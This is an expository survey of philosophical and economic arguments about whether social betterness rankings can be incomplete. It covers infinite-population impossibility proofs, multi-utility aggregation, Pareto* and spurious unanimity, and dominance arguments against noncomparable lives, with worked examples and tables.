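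Sen accepts that his approach will leave more alternatives unranked than Rawls's, which assumes that everyone agrees on the same principles and complies with them. Sen's theory also covers the lives that people actually lead, corruption and other failures to comply, and injustice across national borders, each of which adds considerations that people may weigh differently. But he denies that this is a fault, because incomplete rankings can still guide choice and some of the world's most urgent problems do not require a complete one.

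The reply is convincing when every serious proposal is better than doing nothing. Suppose one party wants to prevent a famine by taxing landowners and another by borrowing. If either policy is better than letting people starve according to every reasonable principle, the government has no excuse for inaction, even though the two policies are unranked. The reply is weaker when the status quo is better according to one of those principles. If some people reasonably think that a tax to reduce inequality would violate property rights, and others that inequality is the greater wrong, the government cannot use shared principles to decide whether to act. Sen is right that a complete theory would not help if its extra rankings were arbitrary. But with an incomplete theory, citizens have to settle their most familiar disputes by other means, such as a vote, and a vote does not establish which policy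 is more just.

Disagreement between people does not by itself show that no complete ranking exists. Each of the three principles in the flute example ranks all four children, and one of those principles could be correct. The incompleteness would then be in what people know or agree on, not in justice itself, even if nobody could prove which principle was correct. Sen makes the stronger claim that some of the incompleteness is assertive, as in Ashraf's case, and would remain after all the reasoning was finished. This claim requires the further premise that more than one way of weighing the values is acceptable and none is uniquely right. The premise is plausible for equity and liberty, but disagreement among reasonable people is only modest evidence for it, since they also disagree about questions that have answers.

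### An argument from impartiality

In *Pareto for the People*, a 2025 talk on joint work with the philosopher Jeremy Goodman, Lederman argues that in some pairs of possible situations, neither is at least as good as the other. His key idea is a particular way of understanding the claim that moral betterness is impartial. The argument does not depend on vague comparisons of welfare, disagreement about values, or comparisons between populations of different sizes, and its assumptions allow levels of individual well-being to be completely ordered.

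Goodman and Lederman (2024) give a proof with these features in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* and credit the result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. The proof concerns a fixed, infinite population and uses two principles besides transitivity.

- *Strong Pareto.* If nobody is worse off in x than in y and somebody is better off, then x is better than y.
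- *Permutation Invariance.* Suppose people trade places, and that they trade in the same way in both x and y. Then x was at least as good as y before the trade if and only if it still is afterwards.

Suppose each person has either a good life, which counts as 1, or a poorer life, which counts as 0. People's numbers are only names and do not indicate when or where they live. In x, only the even-numbered people have good lives, and in y, only the odd-numbered people do. The situation x⁻ is the same as x except that person 2 has a poorer life.

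| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| x⁻ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

If the ranking were complete, x would have to be better than y, worse than y or equally good. Each possibility leads to a contradiction.

- Suppose x is better than y. Let person 1 trade places with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on. This turns x into y and y into x, so by Permutation Invariance y is also better than x, which is impossible.
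- Suppose y is better than x. The same trade implies that x is also better than y.
- Suppose x and y are equally good. By Strong Pareto, x is better than x⁻, so by transitivity y is better than x⁻ too. Now leave person 2 alone and let person 1 trade places with person 4, person 3 with person 6, person 5 with person 8, and so on. This turns y into x⁻ and x⁻ into y. By Permutation Invariance, x⁻ is then also better than y, which is impossible.

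So neither x nor y is at least as good as the other. The three situations have the same structure as the library and the two clinics, with x as the improved clinic, x⁻ as the original one and y as the library. But x and y are mirror images, so any hidden fact that made x better would also have to make y better, unless betterness favours particular people. An opponent therefore cannot reply, as they could about the buildings, that one option really is better and the council has failed to notice. If both principles are true, no complete ranking exists.

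### Which principle to give up

A defender of completeness could adopt anonymity, a stronger form of impartiality on which trading places never changes how good a situation is. All three situations would then be equally good, because people can trade places to turn any of them into any other. But Strong Pareto implies that x is better than x⁻, so the defender would have to give up Strong Pareto.

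Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, offer a reason for preferring anonymity. Climate policies affect which people will exist, so there may be no natural way to match the people in one possible future with those in another. Without such a match, it is unclear what it would mean for nobody to be worse off. This is a good reason not to rely on Strong Pareto when comparing climate policies, but it does not apply to x and x⁻, because the same people exist in both and person 2 is worse off in x⁻. Anonymity still implies that x⁻ is no worse than x. It even implies that things would be no worse if every second person with a good life in x had a poorer one instead, since infinitely many people would still have each kind of life.

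Philosophers have also debated weaker Pareto principles for infinite populations. In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) defend one against Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero, who considered it implausible in such cases.

The alternative is to keep Strong Pareto and reject Permutation Invariance. The catching-up criterion, which economists use to compare endless streams of welfare, does this by adding up welfare in a fixed order, usually the order of generations. If we add in numerical order, y is ahead of x after person 1, level after person 2, ahead after person 3, and so on. Since y is never behind and keeps going ahead, the criterion ranks y above x. But if we counted person 2 before person 1, person 4 before person 3, and so on, x would rank above y. The economist Frank Ramsey thought that when people live should not affect how much they count. If infinitely many people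 lived at the same time, they would also have no order in time.

Jacob Nebel argues in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others. This response is coherent, but it gives up much of what makes impartial concern for everyone attractive.

Finite anonymity, a less demanding kind of impartiality, says that a situation is equally good after finitely many people trade places. Goodman and Lederman note that complete rankings can satisfy both this principle and Strong Pareto. But mathematicians have shown that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking, so a society could never consult one. Arrow wanted social preference to be complete because society has to choose, and such a ranking could not help it choose, though a defender of completeness may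 be content that one exists.

Permutation Invariance might look unmotivated to someone who has already rejected anonymity. If trading places can change how good x and y are, it need not affect both in the same way. Goodman and Lederman reply with the example of the relation of being exactly the same distribution. This relation favours no one, even though trading places usually turns a distribution into a different one. It also satisfies Permutation Invariance, because two identical distributions remain identical to each other when the same people trade places in both. So a relation can be impartial without treating every rearrangement as equally good.

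Lederman has also helped develop an argument for the opposite conclusion. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use plausible principles about lotteries to argue against incomparable values.

### How many gaps impartiality requires

Askell (2018), in *Pareto principles in infinite ethics*, argues from similar principles that there is "ubiquitous incomparability" between infinite worlds. Goodman and Lederman ask how much of the ranking can still be complete. Strong Pareto alone ranks very little. It does not even imply that two people with good lives are better than one if that one is not among the two.

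They prove that, when there are only two levels of welfare, one relation makes every comparison that is compatible with transitivity, Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance. Under this relation, x is at least as good as y if the number of people better off in y is finite and no larger than the number better off in x. So a change that helps five people and harms three is an improvement, as is one that helps infinitely many and harms a million. Two situations are unranked only when infinitely many people do better in each, as in x and y above.

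When welfare levels can be any whole number, the corresponding relation subtracts each person's welfare in y from their welfare in x and adds up the results. Then x is at least as good as y if the total is the same in every order of addition and is not negative, or if it grows without limit in every order. To prove that no acceptable relation ranks more pairs, Goodman and Lederman add three principles. The first is that a lottery is at least as good as y if every possible outcome is. The second is that adding the same amounts of welfare to two situations does not change their ranking. The third is that two lotteries are equally good if each person has the same expected welfare in both.

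The third principle is controversial. Suppose one lottery gives two people good lives if a coin lands heads and poorer lives if it lands tails, while another always gives exactly one of them a good life. Each person has an even chance of a good life in both lotteries, so the principle treats them as equally good. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first, because it never leaves one person better off than the other. Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that the principle comes close to requiring utilitarianism, and show that their result fails if welfare levels can be any real number. The proof that x and y are unranked does not depend on any of this, since it uses only two welfare levels and no lotteries.

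The argument depends on there being infinitely many people. In a finite population, x⁻ has one fewer good life than x, so if x and y have the same number of good lives, no exchange of places can turn y into x⁻. Ranking finite populations by total welfare is complete and satisfies both Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance. The argument therefore counts against the claim that betterness must be complete in every possible case, but it is no reason to think that the library and the clinic are unranked for a town with a few thousand residents.

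## Incompleteness that comes from individuals' own preferences and beliefs

Arrow assumed that every individual can rank every pair of social states, so in his framework any gap in the social ranking must come from how society combines individual rankings. But individuals' own rankings may also have gaps. Burone notes in a 2026 working paper that economists routinely use complete rankings of well-being to identify the worst off, although people's preferences are often incomplete when outcomes combine income, health and social relations.

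The impossibility results of Puppe and Tasnádi and of Pini and colleagues allow for gaps in individuals' preferences, but they use only rankings of outcomes. Economists have found more positive results by also using people's preferences between lotteries, because these show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another.

### Describing an incomplete preference

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a requirement of rationality. He showed that someone who violates it can still have a utility function that agrees with every preference they have. But the function also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked, so it does not show which pairs those are.

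A set of utility functions does. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that if a preference relation satisfies the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

xRy if and only if x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every u in U.

Independence, the most important of those axioms, requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third never changes how they compare. When there are finitely many outcomes, a comparison of two lotteries therefore depends only on the differences between their probabilities. The differences a person accepts form a convex cone, so adding them together or scaling them up gives other differences the person accepts. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function. If the preference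 is complete, one half-space is enough, and the result is ordinary expected utility theory.

Suppose a firm is choosing a work schedule, and an employee, Priya, cares about pay and free time. She thinks pay should get between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, but cannot be more exact.

| Schedule | Pay | Free time | Value if pay counts for 40% | Value if pay counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
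| Long week | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Short week | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Medium week, badly paid | 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Priya prefers both the long week and the short week to the medium week, but she does not rank the long week against the short one.

Incompleteness can also come from beliefs. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a model in which a person has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and xRy holds if x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every distribution in the set. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, note that these preferences satisfy all the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness. In both models, xPy holds if x ranks at least as high as y under every member of the set and higher under at least one.

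### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every individual and society have complete preferences that satisfy expected utility theory, a Pareto principle leads to a form of utilitarianism. The principle is that if everyone considers x at least as good as y, then so does society. It holds exactly when the social utility function has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

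where γ is a constant and none of the weights θ is negative. Under the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone else is, so social expected utility can depend only on individuals' expected utilities. Because expected utility is linear in probabilities for everyone, that dependence must be linear too. The theorem does not determine the weights, so a planner still has to decide how much each person's utility should count.

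Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, replace each utility function with a set of utility functions, because a person may be unable to rank some options or may have a complete ranking that the planner only partly knows. Under a technical condition, they find that the Pareto principle holds exactly when every utility function in society's set is a constant plus a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each person's set.

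Society does not have to use every such combination, so its preferences can be more complete than anyone's. Suppose all the firm's employees are like Priya. The firm may decide that pay counts for exactly 50 per cent, which gives the long week a score of 6 and the short week 5.5. Its ranking is then complete and satisfies the Pareto principle, although no employee ranks the long week above the short one. Society's preferences can also be less complete than its members'. If each employee had an exact but different view about the importance of pay, the firm might rank one schedule above another only when all the employees did.

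Harsanyi's theorem takes people's preferences as fixed. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2013) instead studies rules that must work for every profile of utility sets, and adds a version of IIA under which society's utilities for x and y depend only on individuals' utilities for x and y. This condition lets a rule use much more information than Arrow's IIA does. When each person has one utility function, Pareto and IIA leave little besides weighted sums, but sets allow many more rules. For example, one rule adds two people's utility ranges, while another doubles that sum and then subtracts the original sum. The two rules agree if both people have exact utilities. If each person's utility for an option can be anything from 0 to 1, the first rule gives a range from 0 to 2 and the second a range from −2 to 4. Danan and colleagues find that utilitarian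 rules leave society's utilities least indeterminate, though not always exact.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, also drop the continuity axiom, which rules out one good being infinitely more valuable than another. They describe someone who finds fame and love only roughly comparable, and cares about money only to break ties between options that offer equal fame and love. No set of ordinary utility functions can represent this preference, but a function whose values are vectors or matrices can. If the population is finite and everyone's preferences satisfy independence, the paper's Pareto conditions imply that the sum of such functions, one for each individual, represents the social preference.

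One of those conditions implies that if one person cannot compare x with y and everyone else is indifferent, society cannot compare them either. The condition does not give an undecided person a veto when others have something at stake. Suppose that, on a common scale, moving from y to x raises one person's utility by 1 under one of her two utility functions and lowers it by 1 under the other, while the rest of society gains 5. The total gain is 6 under the first function and 4 under the second, so society can rank x above y.

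### When everyone withholds judgement

The ordinary Pareto principle protects only the comparisons that people make. If every employee leaves the long week and the short week unranked, the firm may put either one first. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that the employees do agree about something, since none of them considers the long week at least as good as the short one. They propose a dual of the Pareto principle, which they call Pareto\*:

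If nobody considers x at least as good as y, then x is not socially at least as good as y.

A person may fail to consider x at least as good as y because they prefer y or because they cannot compare the two. When all individual and social preferences are complete, Pareto\* only requires society to follow unanimous strict preferences. Otherwise, it can rule out a complete social preference. If nobody can compare x with y, then nobody considers either at least as good as the other, so Pareto\* implies that neither xRy nor yRx holds socially.

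Kurata and Nakamura assume that there are two outcomes which every utility function in every individual's set ranks the same way. They show that Pareto\* then holds exactly when, however we pick one utility function from each person's set, society's set contains a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant. Pareto\* thus requires every combination of individual utility functions to produce some social utility function, whereas ordinary Pareto requires every social utility function to come from some combination of individual ones.

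If all members of a society share one set of utility functions, a society that satisfies both principles must have that same set, apart from differences of scale. The firm would therefore have to use the whole range from 40 to 60 per cent and leave the long and short weeks unranked. It could still choose either one, since both are maximal.

Pareto\* is less convincing when people withhold judgement because they lack information. Suppose a town is considering later library hours, and each resident is unsure whether they would gain 3 units or lose 1. Nobody considers the change at least as good as the current hours, so under Pareto\* society may not do so either. But if nearly everyone in a similar town came to like later hours, a planner has good evidence that the change would be an improvement. The residents might change their minds if the planner shared this evidence, but until they do,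 it makes no difference under Pareto\*. If the residents' tastes are unsettled and there is no fact about what they would gain, the planner has no such evidence, and Pareto\* is easier to accept.

A defender of completeness could instead adopt a much weaker condition that Kurata and Nakamura call Non-Reversal. It requires only that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society does not consider y at least as good as x. Under some technical assumptions, Non-Reversal holds if just one social utility function comes from one combination of individual functions. The firm that gives pay a weight of exactly 50 per cent satisfies Non-Reversal.

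### Two experts and a flood barrier

Suppose a flood would cost a town 100 units, and a barrier would prevent all the damage. If the probability of a flood is p, building the barrier is better when it costs less than 100p. The town's two experts both want to minimise the expected loss. The first thinks p is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second thinks it is between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Cost of barrier | First expert | Second expert | Ordinary Pareto | Pareto\* |
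|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | build | build | building is at least as good | not building is not at least as good |
| 30 | unranked | build | no requirement | not building is not at least as good |
| 45 | do not build | build | no requirement | no requirement |
| 60 | do not build | unranked | no requirement | building is not at least as good |
| 80 | do not build | do not build | not building is at least as good | building is not at least as good |

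Suppose society has its own range of probabilities, from a to b. Both experts consider building at least as good as not building whenever the cost is 20 or less, so by ordinary Pareto a must be at least 0.2. Both consider not building at least as good whenever the cost is 70 or more, so b can be at most 0.7. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan and colleagues prove more generally that, when everyone has the same tastes about the options' outcomes, society may use only weighted averages of probability distributions that individuals consider plausible.

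Pareto\* has the opposite effect. If the cost is even slightly above 50, neither expert considers building at least as good as not building, so society's range must extend down to 0.5 or lower. If the cost is slightly below 40, neither considers not building at least as good, so the range must extend up to 0.4 or higher. Society's range must therefore include at least one probability between 0.4 and 0.5. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proves more generally that whichever probability distribution we pick from each person's set, society's set must contain a weighted average of those we picked.

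| Society's probabilities | Ordinary Pareto | Pareto\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 only | satisfied | satisfied |
| 0.7 only | satisfied | violated |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | violated | satisfied |

A society that used only 0.7 would build the barrier at a cost of 60, although the first expert opposes it and the second is undecided. Using 0.45 satisfies both principles and, because it is a single probability, gives society a complete ranking. So the social preference can be complete even when both experts withhold judgement about some barriers.

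The result changes if the first expert becomes less certain and widens the range to 0.2 to 0.6. At a cost of 55, both experts are now undecided, so society must be undecided too. More generally, Pareto\* requires society's range to include every probability that both experts consider plausible, here 0.5 to 0.6. A single probability can't cover that range, so the social preference must be incomplete.

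Society can have a complete ranking when the experts' ranges are far apart but not when they overlap. At a cost of 45, the original experts gave opposite verdicts, and society could compromise between them. At a cost of 55, the experts now have no verdicts to compromise between, so society could rank the options only for a reason that neither expert has supplied.

Precise but conflicting beliefs can also make a planner's ranking incomplete. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, describes a criterion that Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed for cases where psychological biases may have distorted people's beliefs. The planner prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every weighted average of those beliefs. If one expert thought the probability was exactly 0.3 and the other exactly 0.6, this planner would consider every probability from 0.3 to 0.6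 and leave a barrier costing 45 unranked, although each expert had a definite opinion about it. Ordinary Pareto would also allow the planner to use a narrower range.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The two experts wanted the same thing. If people differ in their interests as well as their beliefs, even unanimous agreement may be a poor guide to what is better for them.

Suppose the original experts make a bet. If there is a flood, the first pays the second 55 units, and if there is not, the second pays the first 45. Each also pays a bookmaker a fee of 1 unit. The first expert expects to gain at least 4 units at every flood probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and the second expects to gain at least 4 at every flood probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Both therefore prefer to bet, but together they are certain to lose 2 units. By the Pareto principle, society must consider the bet at least as good as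 not betting, but a society that gives the experts equal weight considers it worse at every probability. If the weights were unequal, we could adjust the stakes to produce the same conflict.

Economists call this spurious unanimity, because the agreement arises only from the experts' disagreements about both what they want and what will happen. Danan and colleagues prove in the same article that, when each individual cares about something to which the others are indifferent, under the Pareto condition society can use only probability distributions that everyone with a positive weight considers plausible. The ranges 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.7 do not overlap, so society must give one expert's interests no weight.

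Their example is European climate policy. Suppose the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60 per cent. Under full Pareto, the European Commission may use only probabilities between 40 and 50 per cent. If Pareto applies only to options on which the governments have the same tastes, the Commission may use any probability from 10 to 60 per cent. If the French range narrows to between 10 and 30 per cent, the Commission cannot give weight to both governments under full Pareto, but it may still use any probability from 10 to 60 per cent under the restricted principle.

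Pareto\* fails more severely when interests conflict. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 units in state A and take 70 from her in state B, and do the reverse for Bob. Ann would expect to gain 10 units if the probability were 0.8, and Bob would expect to gain 10 if it were 0.2, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform. Pareto\* then requires that society not consider the status quo at least as good either. But Ann and Bob together would lose 40 units from the reform in either state.

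The article shows that this problem is general. Given the same diversity of interests, under unrestricted Pareto\*, society can give positive weight to more than one person only if those people share a single exact probability distribution, not just a range of probabilities. The article's positive results therefore concern a version of Pareto\* restricted to cases where people have the same tastes about the possible outcomes. The restricted principle is a plausible guide to combining the opinions of advisers, but it gives a society with conflicting interests much less reason to leave options unranked. A Pareto principle for lotteries with agreed probabilities, which some philosophers use as a premise against incompleteness, avoids the problem of spurious unanimity.

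Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find some probability distributions more plausible than others. Instead of a set with sharp edges, each person has a function c, which is 0 for the most plausible distributions and higher for less plausible ones. Then xRy holds if, for every distribution p,

(expected utility of x under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of y under p).

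So x may fall short of y under an implausible distribution and still count as at least as good. Given diverse interests, Nakamura proves that ordinary Pareto requires society's utility function to be a weighted sum of individuals' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Society's function c₀ must also satisfy c₀(p) ≥ θᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and distribution p, where θᵢ is that person's weight. Since c₀ must be 0 for some distribution, everyone with a positive weight must consider that distribution most plausible.

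This condition is very demanding. If one expert considers 0.44 the most plausible probability and the other 0.45, society must ignore one of them, however similar their opinions are otherwise. If they had instead given ranges of 0.34 to 0.54 and 0.35 to 0.55, society could have used any probability in the overlap. Allowing for degrees of plausibility therefore makes it harder to respect everyone.

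Nakamura's model also allows intransitive preferences, because x can fall short of y by the permitted amount, c(p), and y can fall short of z by the same amount, so that x falls short of z by twice that amount. A transitive social preference must take Bewley's form and use only distributions that everyone with a positive weight considers most plausible. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable weakening of Pareto would avoid the impossibility.

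### A complete ranking for decisions

Society could keep its incomplete relation as a record of firm agreement and construct a complete ranking from it when it needs to decide. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan and colleagues describe a way to do this. Society works out the lowest and highest expected utility of each option across its probabilities, and then gives the option the value

V(x) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

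where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures caution.

Suppose the town uses the range from 0.2 to 0.7. Without a barrier, its expected loss is between 20 and 70 units. With a barrier, its loss is just the cost of building it.

| Caution (α) | Loss the town assigns to not building | When it prefers to build |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | cost below 20 |
| 0.5 | 45 | cost below 45 |
| 1 | 70 | cost below 70 |

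All three rankings put building first at a cost of 10 and last at a cost of 80, as both original experts do. At a cost of 30, a town with α = 0.5 builds and a town with α = 0 does not. Danan and colleagues prove that every transitive completion of the relation that meets a mild continuity condition has this form, although α may differ between options.

The complete ranking can treat two options as tied even when the incomplete relation ranks one strictly above the other. A town with α = 1 does this when two options have the same worst case but one is otherwise better. The town should therefore discard every option that is not maximal under the incomplete relation before it uses the complete ranking.

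The proposal concedes to Arrow that a society that must keep making decisions has good reason to want a complete and transitive ranking, and can have one even if its members leave many options unranked.

Arrow's critics see the proposal as an admission that the extra comparisons do not come from what people agree on. Two towns with the same experts may choose different values of α and rank the same barrier differently, even if neither has misread the evidence. When both experts are undecided, the complete ranking also violates Pareto\*, though the underlying incomplete relation need not. The judgement that the experts' evidence supports therefore remains as incomplete after a decision to build as it was before.

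## Arguments that social betterness is complete after all

A society can use the maximal rule to choose without a complete ranking, so the need to choose does not show that the ranking is complete. But some philosophers argue that of any two social states, one must be at least as good as the other, whether or not anybody has to choose between them. Their premises concern risk, vagueness and the grammar of the word "better", so citing the maximal rule does not rebut them.

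### Two lotteries over lives

Patricia could become an artist, with more creative freedom, or a banker, with more financial security and travel. Tarsney and colleagues use lives like these to argue against incompleteness in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, the 2025 revision of their paper *Share the Sugar*. Let a be a fully described life as an artist, b a life as a banker, and a+ the artist's life with a slightly higher salary. Suppose that b is noncomparable with both a and a+ for the person who lives it.

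A fair coin now settles the lives of two people. In each pair below, the first life belongs to the first person.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | (a, b) | (b, a) |
| Lottery 2 | (a+, a) | (b, b) |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two artists, one of them slightly better paid, or two bankers. The argument relies on two principles about when one lottery is better than another.

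*Negative Dominance* is the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

If no outcome of one lottery is better than any outcome of another, it is hard to see why anyone would be required to choose the first. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, adds that every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle, Negative Dominance. When the ranking is complete, the principle only rules out ranking one lottery above another if the second's worst outcome is at least as good as the first's best.

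*Personal Good.* Suppose each person is as likely to exist under one lottery as under the other. The first lottery is better if, for every person and every life l, it gives that person at least as high a chance as the second does of a life at least as good as l, and for some person and some l the chance is higher.

Personal Good is an *ex ante* Pareto principle, meaning that it applies to people's prospects before the outcome is known. It is weaker than the Pareto principle in Harsanyi's theorem because it applies only when one prospect is better than another on almost any attitude to risk.

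### The contradiction

Three further assumptions connect the lives to the lotteries.

- *Richness.* The betterness relation covers the outcomes and lotteries in the example.
- *Incomparability Transmission.* If two outcomes differ only in which of two noncomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are noncomparable too.
- *Small Improvements.* If an outcome is noncomparable with two others, we can make one person's life in it slightly better, or slightly worse, and leave it noncomparable with both.

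The contradiction then takes five steps.

1. The outcomes (a, a) and (a, b) differ only in the second person's life, so by Incomparability Transmission they are noncomparable. For the same reason, (a, a) is noncomparable with (b, a), and (b, b) is noncomparable with both (a, b) and (b, a).
2. By Small Improvements, we can improve one life in (a, a) and leave the outcome noncomparable with (a, b) and (b, a). Let the result be (a+, a). (If only a slight worsening works, a very similar argument applies.)
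3. So neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.
4. Lottery 1 gives the first person an even chance of a or b, and Lottery 2 an even chance of a+ or b. The second person has an even chance of a or b in both. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better than Lottery 1.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so a and b cannot be noncomparable.

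One might object to the second step that (a+, a) is better than (a, b), because it is better for the first person and not worse for the second. But as Tarsney and colleagues point out, this reasoning leads to cycles. Let b+ be a banker's life that is slightly better than b but still noncomparable with a. Then (a+, b) would be better than (a, a+), which would be better than (b+, a), which would be better than (b, b+), which would be better than (a+, b). In each comparison, one person does better and the other's two lives are noncomparable.

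### When every life is comparable

The argument also applies to the many critics of completeness who think that individual welfare is perfectly comparable and that gaps arise only in weighing one person against another. Sen's planner, for example, counts one unit of person 2's welfare as 0.5 to 2 units of person 1's, and so cannot rank the status quo against a change that takes two units from person 1 and gives three to person 2.

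Now suppose there are two such pairs of people. Let A be the status quo for a pair and B the change.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first pair A, second pair B | first pair B, second pair A |
| Lottery 2 | both pairs A, with 0.1 extra for person 1 in the first pair | both pairs B |

Compared with either outcome of Lottery 1, the Heads outcome of Lottery 2 undoes the change for one pair and adds 0.1. The net effect ranges from −3.9 to +0.6, depending on the weight. The Tails outcome makes the change for one more pair, with an effect between −0.5 and +4. Both outcomes of Lottery 2 are therefore unranked against both outcomes of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better. But one person has better prospects under Lottery 2 and the other three have the same prospects under both lotteries, so by Personal Good Lottery 2 is better.

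Tarsney and colleagues prove a general version. They call two distributions of lives strongly incomparable if replacing one with the other for some group produces a noncomparable outcome whatever happens to everyone else. Negative Dominance, Personal Good, Richness and Small Improvements together imply that no distributions are strongly incomparable. A critic may suspect that what happens to everyone else sometimes matters, especially if equality across the whole society has value. But the proof needs only one case with the right structure, and it is hard to think of a plausible incomplete ranking without one.

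They also extend the conclusion from outcomes to lotteries. They take a lottery with n equally likely outcomes, replace each outcome with an equally good one that contains different people, and then move all of these people into a single outcome, leaving the others empty. Nobody's prospects change in the second step, so by Personal Good the lottery is exactly as good as before. Two lotteries can therefore be compared by comparing two very large populations, and if outcomes have a complete ranking, so do these lotteries. The proof also assumes that betterness is transitive, that better chances of better outcomes make a lottery better, and that any sufficiently large group of people could realise any given level of overall value. The last assumption is fairly demanding, but it is hard to reject if one already accepts that all outcomes are comparable and that no particular people matter more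 than others.

### Giving up Negative Dominance

A critic of completeness who accepts the auxiliary assumptions must reject either Negative Dominance or Personal Good. Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to reject Negative Dominance, and some familiar theories already reject it.

Some theories compare populations of different sizes using a critical level, which is the welfare a person must have for their existence to make an outcome better. If we are unsure of the right level, we can use a range, and count one lottery as at least as good as another if it does at least as well at every level in the range. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, show that a theory of this general kind follows from some basic axioms if society ranks lotteries by a set of expected utilities and respects an *ex ante*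 Pareto principle.

In this example, the critical level lies between 0 and 2. Lottery 1 creates exactly one of two people, with a welfare of 1. Lottery 2 has a 50% chance of creating both people, with welfare levels of 1.1 and 1, and a 50% chance of creating neither. The table shows total welfare above the critical level.

| | Critical level 0 | Critical level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | −1 |
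| Two people | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lottery 2 | 1.05 | −0.95 |

Lottery 2 is 0.05 ahead at every critical level, so it is better. But creating both people is unranked against creating one, and so is creating nobody, which violates Negative Dominance. This happens because some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than what Lottery 1 produces at each critical level, but which outcome that is depends on the level. If the level is low, it is creating both people, and if the level is high, it is creating nobody.

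Tarsney and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker principle: one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The example of the artist and the banker satisfies this principle, because (a+, a) is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1 if a is at least as good as b, and (b, b) is better than both if b is better than a. Much of the appeal of Negative Dominance may come from this weaker principle, which they conjecture is compatible with incompleteness when populations and lotteries are finite.

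Critics of completeness also have a reason to reject Negative Dominance that does not involve Pareto principles, because it conflicts with Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks but does not rank every exchange between them. She values each linearly and is neutral about risk. She prefers neither (4, −2), which means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, nor (−2, 4) to what she has.

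- A die roll with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is worth exactly nothing to Mira, because the gains and losses of each kind cancel out.
- She prefers the roll if we add four marbles to the second prize and four matchsticks to the last, turning them into (−4, 4) and (4, −4). So she prefers the improved roll to what she has.
- The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) include the same number of marbles, so an even chance of either is worth (−2, 4) to her. Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth (4, −2).
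- By Independence, the improved roll is therefore exactly as good for her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). She must prefer this gamble to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes.

Anyone who represents Mira's preferences by a set of utility functions must accept Independence and reject Negative Dominance, and so already has a reply to the dominance argument. Lederman explores keeping Negative Dominance and giving up Independence instead, and proves that a fairly strong theory of this kind is consistent. But giving up Independence does not answer the dominance argument against noncomparable lives, because that argument does not use Independence.

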